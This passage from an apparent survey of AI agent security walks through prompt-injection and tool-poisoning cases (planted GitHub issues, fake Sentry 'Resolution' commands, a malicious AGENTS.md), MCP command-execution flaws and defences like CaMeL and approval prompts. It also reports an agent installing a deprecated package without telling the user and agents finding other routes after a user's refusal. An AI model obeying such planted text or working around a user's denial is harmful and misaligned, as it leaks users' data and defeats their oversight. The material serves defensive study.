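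OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* covers more than a dozen products. An outsider's command could reach the launch in several ways.

| How the command got in | Example | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A settings page that required no login | LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications | Maintainers acknowledged the January 2026 report in March |
| A settings page for logged-in users | LiteLLM, a gateway to language models | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
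| A permitted program that could run other programs | Upsonic, a toolkit for building agents | Developers added a warning |
| A connection type missing from the settings page but accepted by the server | Letta, a platform for agents with memory | Fixed on the company's own site |
| Text that led an agent to edit its own configuration | Windsurf, a code editor | OX listed the flaw as reported, with no patch |

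Letta's settings page offered only remote connections, but its server did not enforce this limit and still accepted the stdio type. The researchers altered the request after it left the page and ran a command on Letta's production machines.

Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, did check commands on the receiving side, permitting only a few and removing special characters. One permitted command was npx, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages and can also run other commands. OX Security got past the check in one step by putting its own command in npx's arguments.

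Windsurf's agent could write to mcp.json itself. Instructions from a malicious website made the agent add a server, and the editor started that server without showing the user what had changed. OX calls the attack "zero-click", although its demonstration begins with the user copying a prompt from the attacker's site. Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot could also end up with a malicious entry, but only if the user approved the edit.

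OX's headline figure was "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, a VentureBeat article from May 2026, OX extrapolated it from about 7,000 servers on public addresses, a nearly 29-fold increase. The 7,000 is a believable count of reachable servers, since Censys had more than 21,000 in its data by 6 May. But a reachable server is vulnerable to this attack only if outsiders can choose a command for it to run, and counting addresses doesn't show whether they can.

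The LangFlow figure is better evidence. OX used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 915 LangFlow instances, and any visitor to one could obtain a session token and add a server. Smimite, whose company makes its own tool server, writes in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that the headline suggests more than the narrower technical finding supports. That seems right about the 200,000 figure, but OX ran commands on live services, which shows that the flaw was real.

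### A design flaw or expected behaviour?

OX Security calls the launch behaviour "an architectural design decision baked into Anthropic's official MCP SDKs" (the libraries that developers build on) in its summary of the research. It wanted those libraries to run only commands that a developer had approved in advance. As a fallback, it proposed that they run arbitrary commands only after a developer had switched on a setting whose name made the danger clear.

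Anthropic, which created MCP, declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected", the only word it put on record, according to VentureBeat. OX says Anthropic considers the launch method a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what they pass to it. Because this is a paraphrase by a critic of the design, it doesn't establish how Anthropic would respond to each of OX's proposals.

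Anthropic had already donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, and the project has its own security policy. The Model Context Protocol policy states that "a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to run a server with reduced rights has to enforce that restriction themselves. This position is reasonable for what a server can do after it starts, but it doesn't answer OX's complaint about who gets to choose the server.

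The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance lists malicious startup commands among the risks of local servers and makes hosts responsible for addressing them. A host with one-click installation must show the full, exact command, warn that it will run code on the user's system, and get the user's approval. The guidance also recommends that the host run the server in a sandbox. The project accepts that the danger exists but disagrees with OX about which program has to deal with it.

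After OX's report, Anthropic changed its guidance to recommend using MCP adapters "with caution", as SecurityWeek reported. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* objects that this changed the documentation but not the code. It also quotes replies from Cursor, which said the behaviour is by design because the user has to accept an edit to mcp.json, and from Google, which called the problem in Gemini-CLI a known issue and planned no fix in the near term.

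Anthropic's side has a good technical argument. A library that starts local programs receives a string of text with no indication of whether a developer wrote it or a stranger typed it into a web page. LangFlow's code could distinguish the two because it received the web request. A programming language's ordinary functions for starting a process are just as dangerous with a stranger's input, and few people would call that a flaw in the language. The attack also doesn't use the protocol, since it does its damage before the two programs exchange any MCP message.

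Still, so many teams made the same mistake that the libraries' design probably contributed. OX Security lists five similar flaws that other researchers had reported separately in 2025 and 2026. A developer who passes a user's input to "StdioServerParameters" gets no hint from the name that the input will run as a command. OX's proposed setting would at least have forced developers to notice the choice, and it would take little effort. It might not have prevented LangFlow's flaw, because LangFlow's developers wanted users to add their own servers and could have turned the setting on.

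The small library llmist already works much as OX proposed. According to its *MCP Security*, llmist refuses any command missing from its allowlist, a list of permitted programs, unless the developer marks that server as trusted. It also rejects spaces and special characters in the command, so that nobody can hide a second command there. This rule would not have stopped the Flowise bypass, because OX put its command in the separate list of arguments. *MCP Security* describes the allowlist as necessary but not sufficient.

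### A planted file in the Downloads folder

In the Windsurf attack, an agent changed its configuration after reading a web page. A file on the user's disk can have the same effect. Coding agents look for instruction files, often named AGENTS.md, in the folder where they start. Developers use these files to tell the agent how to test a project or which style to follow, and the agent is supposed to obey them.

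On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file contained instructions for the agent to install function-color, a known malicious package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any code ran. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that the 13-kilobyte file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and near the end presented the installation as setting up tools for the user's task.

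Forever then ran the original file in an isolated virtual machine. OpenAI's Codex carried out the attacker's command in more than 90 percent of attempts. The researchers also reproduced the attack on Anthropic's Claude Code. In both cases the planted file made the agent rewrite its own configuration, after which an attacker could run code or take the agent's login token. Codex also keeps its list of MCP servers in its configuration, so an attacker who can make the agent edit that file can also make it register the attacker's server. The host may then start that server again in later sessions.

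Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever showed that a web page can save a file there without a click and choose its name and contents, but not that the real file arrived that way. Forever also reports that about half its customers run coding agents in Downloads. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that the company sells monitoring for AI agents and produced these figures itself. He also notes that since September Claude Code has read AGENTS.md when a folder contains no CLAUDE.md, the file it normally looks for. So one planted file can now reach both products.

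Hosts could do more to protect users from instruction files, although Forever concludes that "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch" because an agent that follows AGENTS.md is working as designed. Forever explains that operating systems won't run a program from the internet until the user approves it. A host could treat instruction files the same way, by ignoring any it finds in Downloads or asking before it first follows one from an unfamiliar folder. It could also prevent the agent from changing its own configuration. Until hosts do this, users can follow security engineer Marc David's advice in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) never to start an agent in Downloads and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run.

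### Servers that nobody maintains

An agent can also choose a bad server without any attacker. When a developer asks for "a GitHub MCP", the agent may pick a package it remembers but that its maintainers have since abandoned. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that Glow Labs, a security research group, found this in transcripts of real coding sessions. In one session, the agent chose an old reference server from Anthropic over GitHub's own server. The reference server's archived repository carries a warning that no security updates are coming.

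In 98 percent of the sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package's name from its training data. In the other 2 percent, the user had asked for the old package by name. Glow Labs examined only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, so these percentages don't show how often agents make this mistake overall. The pattern appeared in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The deprecated packages have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Automated systems may download the same package many times, so this isn't a count of users, but people and programs clearly still rely on these packages.

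Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the reference servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to get the agent to start a different program on the machine instead of the browser. The host allows the call because the developer had already approved web browsing. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025. Glow Labs has seen no attacks that use the flaw.

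Checking a package before installation helps only if the agent acts on the result. In one session, the agent looked up the package on npm, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. If ordinary code in the host had made the same lookup and refused the installation, the outcome would not have depended on the model's judgement.

Company security tools also have trouble with these servers. The host starts them through npx, so they don't appear in a project's list of dependencies, where many scanners look. The flaws have no CVE numbers, the public identifiers that scanners use to recognise known vulnerabilities. Monitoring software on the computer detects a trusted process installing a public package, which is routine on developers' machines.

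### Where a check would have worked

Four parts of the system could decide whether a local server starts, or limit it once it is running. The table gives estimates of what each would have done if it had worked as intended.

| Enforcement point | Stranger's command in a web form | Agent led to add a server | Abandoned server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protocol library with an allowlist | Blocks unlisted programs; a permitted launcher can still run others | The same | No effect, because npx would normally be permitted |
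| Host that controls its configuration | Blocks it if only administrators can add local servers | Blocks it if the agent can't edit the file | Blocks it only if the host checks the package's status |
| Operating-system sandbox | The program runs but can reach little | The same | Limits the damage from the Puppeteer flaw |
| Approved registry that the host enforces | Blocks unlisted servers | Blocks unlisted servers | Blocks it if the registry removes abandoned servers |

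This table only partly covers the malicious package in Forever's case. An agent can install a package with an ordinary command, without starting an MCP server, so a check in the MCP library or a registry of servers may miss it. A sandbox around the agent itself would still limit what the package could do.

The host has the best information for deciding which local tool servers may start, because it can record whether a user, a web visitor or the agent proposed each configuration entry. It loses this advantage if the agent can edit the configuration file directly. If a host's file checks are as weak as those Pirch and colleagues found, the operating system needs to block the agent's access to the file.

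A sandbox works even when nobody knows who wrote the command or what it does. But it can't remove the access a server needs for its job, so a malicious mail server in a sandbox can still read mail. Some vendors rejected OX Security's reports because their products already ran commands in a sandbox. OX Security agreed that this protected other users' data, but replied that attackers could still use the vendors' machines to mine cryptocurrency or route traffic.

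A registry's reliability depends on its admission checks, and 9 of 11 MCP registries accepted a malicious test entry that OX Security submitted. OX still recommends installing servers from verified sources, such as the official GitHub registry. The abandoned GitHub server came from Anthropic, so a publisher's reputation isn't enough, and a registry also has to keep checking whether anyone maintains the servers it lists. The Model Context Protocol project has assigned server identity and provenance to its working groups for server descriptions and the registry, and the isolation of stdio processes to its transports working group.

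Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, wants hosts to refuse deprecated servers, including those already installed, or at least warn the user. He adds that this "works only if every harness does it". A harness is the program that runs the model, such as Cursor or Claude Code, and a check in one does not protect a developer when they use the other. The package's owners could protect everyone by fixing the flaws, but they no longer maintain it.

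## Planted instructions that pass every access check

An agent can do something its user never wanted even when the host starts only trusted servers and every token is valid. The tool server has no access to the conversation in the host, so if a stranger's text has misled the agent, the server receives only a well-formed request from a legitimate account.

The limit P(c) ∩ D(m) doesn't catch a request prompted by planted text, because the misled agent writes the declaration D(m) itself and the rights in P(c) are the ones the user gave it. If planted text leads the agent to fetch a private file, the agent declares "read" in its message, the policy allows reading, and the server returns the file.

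### A public issue and a private repository

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, some public and some private. Anyone with an account can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and files and propose changes wherever the user's token allows. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed how these ordinary abilities can together cause a leak.

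The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. They posted an issue in the public repository asking for more information about the game's author. The user then asked Claude Desktop, running the Claude 4 Opus model, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected personal details from the private repositories and put them in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read. It included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

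| Step | Receiver | Check that passed | Missing check that would have helped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger opens the issue | GitHub | Anyone may open issues on a public repository | None, unless GitHub stops accepting strangers' bug reports |
| The agent requests the open issues | GitHub's tool server | The token covers the repository | None; the user asked for this |
| The issues come back | Host | The result has the expected format | A rule that a stranger's text can't choose the next call |
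| The agent requests private files | GitHub's tool server | The token covers the private repositories too | A token for the public repository only |
| The private files come back | Host | The result has the expected format | A record that this data is private |
| The agent opens the pull request | GitHub's tool server | The token allows changes to the public repository | A rule against sending private data to a public place |

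The account's owner might make any one of these calls during normal work. GitHub sees the whole sequence, so it could block an agent from publishing anything after reading a private repository. That rule would also block legitimate work, because developers often copy their own private work into public projects and GitHub can't tell whether the owner intended the copy. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't solve the problem with changes to its server alone.

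GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access keys. This could stop an agent from publishing a key, but it could miss a salary or a plan to move abroad, because these look like ordinary text.

Invariant Labs reported a successful demonstration of the attack but gave no success rate, so its post doesn't show how often the attack would have worked.

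### A false error report

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. A website that uses it includes a key in the page's code so that visitors' browsers can send reports, and anyone can read that key. Sentry considers this safe because the key only allows sending reports.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) described how the company used such keys to submit false errors. Each report included a "Resolution" section that looked like Sentry's own advice and contained a command. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command on the developer's computer. The command installed a package that Tenet controlled, giving the company access to cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

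Sentry, the first receiver, checked the key and found it valid, but the key doesn't identify the sender. A stricter check would be hard to add because the legitimate senders are strangers' browsers, and those strangers could read any secret stored there.

The agent then asked Sentry's tool server for unresolved errors. The server's access check correctly allowed the request, because the developer had asked for the errors and had the right to read them. The host received the reports and passed them to the model. The host had no rule that text from an unknown sender may describe an error but may not give a command.

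Finally, the operating system ran the command with the developer's permissions. A sandbox would have limited the damage, and a rule against installing unfamiliar packages would have prevented it. Sentry's tool server only returns data, and the agent ran the command with a separate tool, so a company that reviewed each tool on its own could have approved both.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose Sentry keys exposed them to false error reports, and it saw more than 100 agents act on injected errors. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the attack succeeded 85 percent of the time in controlled tests and worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't stop them. The 2,388 figure is weak evidence of how many companies an attacker could break into, and the agents that ran Tenet's code are much better evidence, because Sentry accepts reports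 from strangers by design and the attack also needs an agent that reads them and can run commands.

Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string. An attacker can get around that filter by rewording the report. Still, Sentry is right that it can't remove everything outsiders write, because an error report often has to include the input that caused the error. But Sentry could tell hosts which parts of a report an outsider might have written.

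Tenet says that no security control detects the attack because "every step is authorized". The accounts had the necessary permissions, but the developer never agreed to install that package. An approval prompt before each command, a sandbox or a restricted network connection could have interrupted the attack.

### Planted text without an instruction

A filter that removes instructions from outside material might have caught the planted text in both cases, since that text told the agent to do something new. But it would also remove useful text, because error reports and project documentation contain many legitimate instructions, and it would miss attacks that contain no instructions.

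*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines outside text as an injection if it is an attempt to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In one of the paper's cases, a marketplace's agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has said that the order record determines the refund. The record authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence includes a claim that policy adds a $175 repair allowance, which would raise the refund to $1,074.99. This claim is an injection because the buyer may describe the damage but has no authority over the refund policy.

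The researchers built 90 such cases and tested five models. Without a defence, 17.0 percent of attacks succeeded. A filter that detects and removes planted text lowered this to 6.6 percent. The filter worked better against text that stated a new goal (2.4 percent succeeded) than against false claims about the current situation (12.1 percent). Rules about which tools the agent could use lowered the success rate only to 15.4 percent. The agent was supposed to issue a refund, so a rule that allowed refunds also allowed the inflated one.

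A receiver can stop this attack without knowing anything about the conversation. The marketplace's refund service has the order record and can refuse to pay more than $899.99. But in 38 of the 90 cases the harm was in free text, such as the body of an email, and a mail service has no record to compare that text with.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Text from a tool server reaches the model before the agent calls a tool. The host requests a list of tools from each server, and the server returns a name, a plain-language description and an input format for each tool. The model uses these to choose a tool. In tool poisoning, a server puts instructions for the agent in a tool's description.

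Instructions planted in one company's tool can change how the agent uses another company's tool. In the Lisbon booking, the weather tool's description could include an instruction to put the user's passport number in every hotel request. The hotel's server would then receive the number from a properly identified caller. The weather server might never receive another call, so checking calls to it would not help.

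Invariant Labs distinguishes tool poisoning from the GitHub attack it described, which works even if every tool is trustworthy. For the host, though, a planted GitHub issue and a poisoned tool description pose the same problem, because both bring outside text into the model's context, where it can affect later tool calls.

A host could save each description when the user approves a server and ask for approval again if the text changes. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority verifies that MCP tools' names and descriptions fully describe their effects. Descriptions also change often. *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the security company PromptArmor studied 2,517 connectors, the services that users can link to ChatGPT and Claude, and that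 931 of them changed in six weeks. Vendors rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use. The Dropbox connector grew from 8 tools to 24, including its first four that can destroy data.

Most of these were probably routine updates. If the host asked about every one, users would soon stop reading the questions. The host could at least leave new tools off until the user enables them, which would have kept the agent from using Dropbox's four destructive tools without permission.

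Another option is to have a model read the descriptions and sort tools by what they do. Yan built a proxy that does this and applies the user's rules to each category. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a category, the proxy failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in it. The test used honest descriptions, so misleading ones might get more forbidden tools past the proxy.

### Narrower tokens and separate readers

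If the GitHub token had covered only the Pacman repository, GitHub's server would have rejected the agent's request for private files, whatever instructions the issue contained. This ordinary receiver-side enforcement was the simplest defence in that case. But someone has to choose the token's scope before the work starts, and a developer who moves between ten repositories will be tempted to create one token for all of them.

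Invariant Labs, which sells agent-monitoring software, proposed limiting agents to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the demonstration when the agent moved from the game's repository to the private ones. An agent would also need separate sessions to update a library and a project that uses it, if the two are in different repositories. The host or a proxy would be the natural place to enforce the rule, because MCP no longer groups requests into sessions that GitHub's server could identify.

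Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak. For example, an agent that reads strangers' issues could work without access to private files, or without permission to publish. A host that tries to stop data from being sent out has to find every route, including answers that leak data when the host displays them.

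Separating reading from acting may not be enough to solve the Sentry case. Suppose one agent can read error reports but not run commands, and a second agent makes repairs. The second agent needs the first one's findings, so if the first copies the false "Resolution" into its diagnosis, the command still reaches an agent that can run it.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 to let an agent use outside text without that text determining its actions. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts fit together.

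A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data. It writes a short program containing every tool call the task might need. For the request in the GitHub demonstration, the program might be

```
issues = list_issues("pacman")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these issues", issues)
show(summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the issues in a variable whose contents never reach the planning model. A second, quarantined model reads the issues and writes the summary, but it can't call tools. The planted issue could distort the summary, but it couldn't make the agent open a private repository, because the program has no line that does so.

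The interpreter also records where each value came from and which other values it depends on. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a security policy. A policy could stop the agent from emailing anything derived from private data to a person who isn't allowed to read that data. Although an attacker can't add a step, without such a policy they may still change the content of an email the user wanted to send.

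CaMeL trusts tool descriptions, so a poisoned description reaches the planning model directly. It also has trouble with tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds. In the Sentry case, the developer asked the agent to fix the unresolved errors, and nobody can write a program to fix them before reading the errors.

The original evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was substantially more secure on this benchmark than limiting the agent's tools, marking outside text, or repeating the user's request after that text, and that the drop in completed tasks was comparatively modest.

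#### When one agent calls another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection fails when protected agents work together. They built a system in which a main agent could call one agent that read a database and another that sent messages. Each ran its own copy of CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as the model. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

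The main agent and the database agent followed their plans, but the main agent's program inserted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and added the email to its plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the same failure is possible in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass results to each other in the usual ways. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a message, which the next planning model reads, and a set of variables, which it doesn't. The interpreter blocks any call whose message depends on a tool's output. Outside data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add new ones.

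Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 36.1 percent for GPT-4.1 to 1.5 percent for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. The average fell to 0.2 percent with a separate CaMeL for each agent and to zero with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5's result without CaMeL doesn't show that it is safe, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model. The researchers also cite a large test in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model.

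#### The cost in completed tasks

More recent evidence is mixed on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. On a benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. In the cases from Zhang and colleagues, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.0 to 1.3 percent, but it also cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 95.3 to 13.3 percent. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar pattern on newly generated attacks, with a 2.5 percent attack success rate and 27.5 percent utility.

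Policy strictness probably explains much of the difference. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no security policy, so it controlled only which steps the agent could take. Zhang and colleagues also required values such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields, in tasks where the agent had to look those values up. Their low attack rate is less impressive than it seems because the agent rarely completed any refund, correct or not.

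Tracking data also depends on information that no single party has. GitHub has a record of which account wrote each issue, and Sentry's developers know that anyone could have sent an error, but only the host has the user's request. Zhang and colleagues had to define the trust labels for each tool's results themselves. If servers supplied such labels with their data, hosts could apply much more precise rules.

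Few users have any of this protection. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems in April 2026. None of the systems let users label data by how much they trusted it, and none checked each action against the original request. Fifteen asked users to approve actions as the agent worked.

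### What approval prompts catch

Wang and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved because only the user knows what they meant. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves many decisions open, and a better model can't supply information that the request doesn't contain. They add that an attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead a second model that checks it. They are less convincing when they treat the popularity of approval prompts as evidence that prompts work, since prompts could also be popular because they are easy to build and make the user responsible for the result.

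Approval prompts can catch the attacks in this section. Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default. A user who had asked about a public game would have had good reason to refuse a request to read a private repository. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the tool calls.

A prompt for the command in the Sentry case would have been harder to judge because it would have named a package that appeared to fix the error, and the user couldn't have seen what the package did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. One prompt was for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the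 script contains. Even a correct prompt may not be enough if the action changes between approval and execution.

The host also has to make sure an approval came from a person. The Next Web describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant that started certain built-in tasks after a click. The assistant didn't check whether a person had clicked, so another browser extension could forge a click and have it read the user's email.

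#### How closely people look

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving actions. But developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

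Of the developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, and they don't show that hearing about incidents makes anyone careless, but they suggest that warnings alone won't get developers to review actions closely before approving them.

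In August 2026, Yan's experiment directly measured the decisions of 113 people without a software background as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
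| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which sent doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own standing rules for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Even people who saw every action approved about 40 percent of the unrequested ones. One of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, seemed so helpful that 30 of the 34 people in this group approved it. They still approved about a third of the other six. Some may have liked the idea of a lounge pass, and no real money was at stake. On the other hand, the prompts described each action accurately in plain language, while an attacker would try to make the action look necessary.

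Reducing the number of prompts didn't make people more careful. The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user for approval, along with only three others, and people still approved nearly half of the unrequested ones. Standing rules did worst because people avoided firm ones. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when asked.

Repeated approval is therefore weak evidence of what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A host that stops asking after ten approvals could be mistaking fatigue for consent. Users could judge prompts more easily if they showed what an action would do, where any data would go and whether the action could be undone.

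*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to finish a task after a user denies a request. A developer who refuses to install a suspicious package may soon see a different command that downloads the same code. To enforce the refusal, the host has to block the download, for example by cutting off access to the address it comes from.

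## How A2A agents identify and authorise one another

In the last step of the Lisbon booking, the travel application asks the hotel's agent to turn hold h-48213 into a reservation. The two agents belong to different companies, so each side has to decide how far to trust the other. The Agentic AI Foundation took on A2A as a hosted project in August 2026 and reports that more than 150 organisations back it (*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

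### One task, from card to callback

The travel application first needs the hotel's Agent Card, a document that describes an agent to its callers. It can fetch the card from a fixed location on the hotel's website, look it up in a catalogue or read it from its own settings. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists what a card contains: the agent's name, the addresses where it takes requests, the login methods it accepts and its optional features. A card also lists the agent's skills, each with a plain-language description, tags and often sample requests. The hotel's card might list a skill called confirm-hold. The hotel can also give a more detailed card to callers who have logged in.

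The application then needs a credential, which it gets outside A2A, for example through the same OAuth steps that MCP uses. AGNTCY points out that someone usually has to register the application with each partner company first, and that the client metadata documents MCP now prefers could remove this step. The application sends the credential in a header with every request, and the hotel's server must check it every time. The text for the model is in the request body, and writing there that the message comes from the hotel's manager doesn't change the caller's identity.

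The request is a message made of parts, which can be text, files or structured data. The hotel's agent may answer a simple question directly, but for a booking it would normally open a task and give it an ID. If the agent needs the guest's name, it sets the task's state to "input required" and asks for it. The application replies with a message that has the same task ID. When the booking is done, the agent marks the task as completed and attaches the confirmation as an artifact, A2A's term for a result. A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected. Once a task has ended, it accepts no more messages.

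As with hold numbers, the hotel's server must check that the caller may see a task before returning anything about it. Ghumare adds that a server should give the same answer for a task that doesn't exist and one the caller may not see. Otherwise, a stranger could try many task IDs and learn which ones were real.

Some jobs take hours, perhaps because a hotel employee has to approve the booking. The travel application can then give the hotel's agent a callback address for updates. The application becomes the receiver, and anyone who knows the address could send it a false "booking confirmed". It has to check the credential that comes with each update, and it should also check that it opened the task. Ghumare recommends a separate secret for each callback, so that a leaked secret exposes only one task. The hotel's agent also takes a risk by sending requests to an address its caller chose.

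### What agents keep to themselves

A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* treats a remote agent as an ordinary web application whose memory and tools stay private. The hotel's agent can therefore use confidential prices, other guests' records and commercially sensitive instructions without showing them to the travel application. The hotel can also replace its model or tools without asking its callers to change anything.

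This privacy also means the travel application can't see whether the hotel's agent passed the job to a third company, which tools it used, or whether planted text misled it. The application sees only the messages, the task's state and the result. The hotel's agent, in turn, can't see the user's conversation. A2A labels each message with the role "user" or "agent", and a calling agent's request has the role "user", so the hotel can't tell from the label whether a person typed the request or a misled agent wrote it.

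### What the specification requires

A2A's rules are strict about when a receiver must make a check. They say much less about what the answer should be.

| Matter | Required | Left to the agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption | Encrypted connections in production | Whether the client verifies the server's certificate (recommended) |
| Caller's identity | The server authenticates every request | Which login method to accept |
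| Authorisation | The server checks every operation and shows callers only the tasks they may see | Who may do what |
| Card signatures | A client that verifies a signature follows set steps | Whether to sign a card, and whether to verify it (recommended) |
| Approval during a task | The agent pauses the task and normally explains what it needs | What the approval covers and how long it lasts |
| Callbacks | The sender includes credentials and the receiver checks them | Whether to refuse private network addresses (recommended) |
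| Message content | The agent validates its input | How to recognise a planted instruction |

The authorisation row matters most. A hotel's agent could let every logged-in caller cancel every booking and still conform to A2A, if the hotel had defined its rules that way and checked them each time. This freedom is hard to avoid because A2A's designers can't know whether a hotel wants travel agencies to cancel each other's bookings, and a bank or a hospital would need quite different rules.

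The case for leaving signatures optional is weaker. Every client needs to verify that a card came from the company it names, so one rule could serve them all. Compulsory signatures would make small test deployments more work, but the specification could require them only in production, as it already does with encryption.

### What a signed card proves

To sign its card, the hotel first writes it in a canonical form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. Two programs that hold the same card then get exactly the same characters. The hotel leaves out the signatures field, since a signature can't cover itself. It then calculates

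s = Sign(k, h.c),

where k is the hotel's private key, h is an encoded header that names the key and the signing method, and c is the encoded card. The travel application rebuilds c from the card it received and checks s with the hotel's public key. If someone has changed the address to which the application should send bookings, the check fails.

The header may contain an address from which the application can fetch the public key. An attacker can therefore write a false hotel card, sign it with their own key and give the address of the matching public key. The signature will then pass the check. A valid signature protects the application only if the application already has a record of which key or web domain belongs to the hotel. The specification lets clients keep a list of trusted keys but doesn't require them to. An attacker can also remove the signature, and an application that accepts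 unsigned cards won't detect the removal.

Ghumare still puts verification first among the protections a client can add, because "an unverified card is a URL a stranger chose for you". This is good advice if the client also checks whose key signed the card. AGNTCY similarly says that its own signed credentials show where an agent comes from, but that each company must decide whether to trust the issuer.

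A valid signature from the right company doesn't prove what an agent does. The signature covers the skills listed on the card, but it doesn't limit what the program behind the card can do. The program could have a capability that the card omits, such as copying passport numbers to a marketing database, or it could lack a skill that the card lists. The hotel's signature would be valid whether the card was accurate, misleading or carelessly written.

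The application also can't simply test B against S, because A2A doesn't define what a skill means. Ghumare notes that a skill is only names, tags and examples, so matching a job to an agent requires a model's judgement or the developer's own table. The descriptions also usually go into the calling model's context, where a planted instruction can act like a poisoned tool description in MCP. If the card is signed, the signature protects that instruction from alteration along with the rest of the card.

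### Choosing among false cards

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents cope with false cards and hidden capabilities. They built their test system from the A2A project's official samples, with a host agent that could call three remote agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave it tools and cards for travel, healthcare and finance settings.

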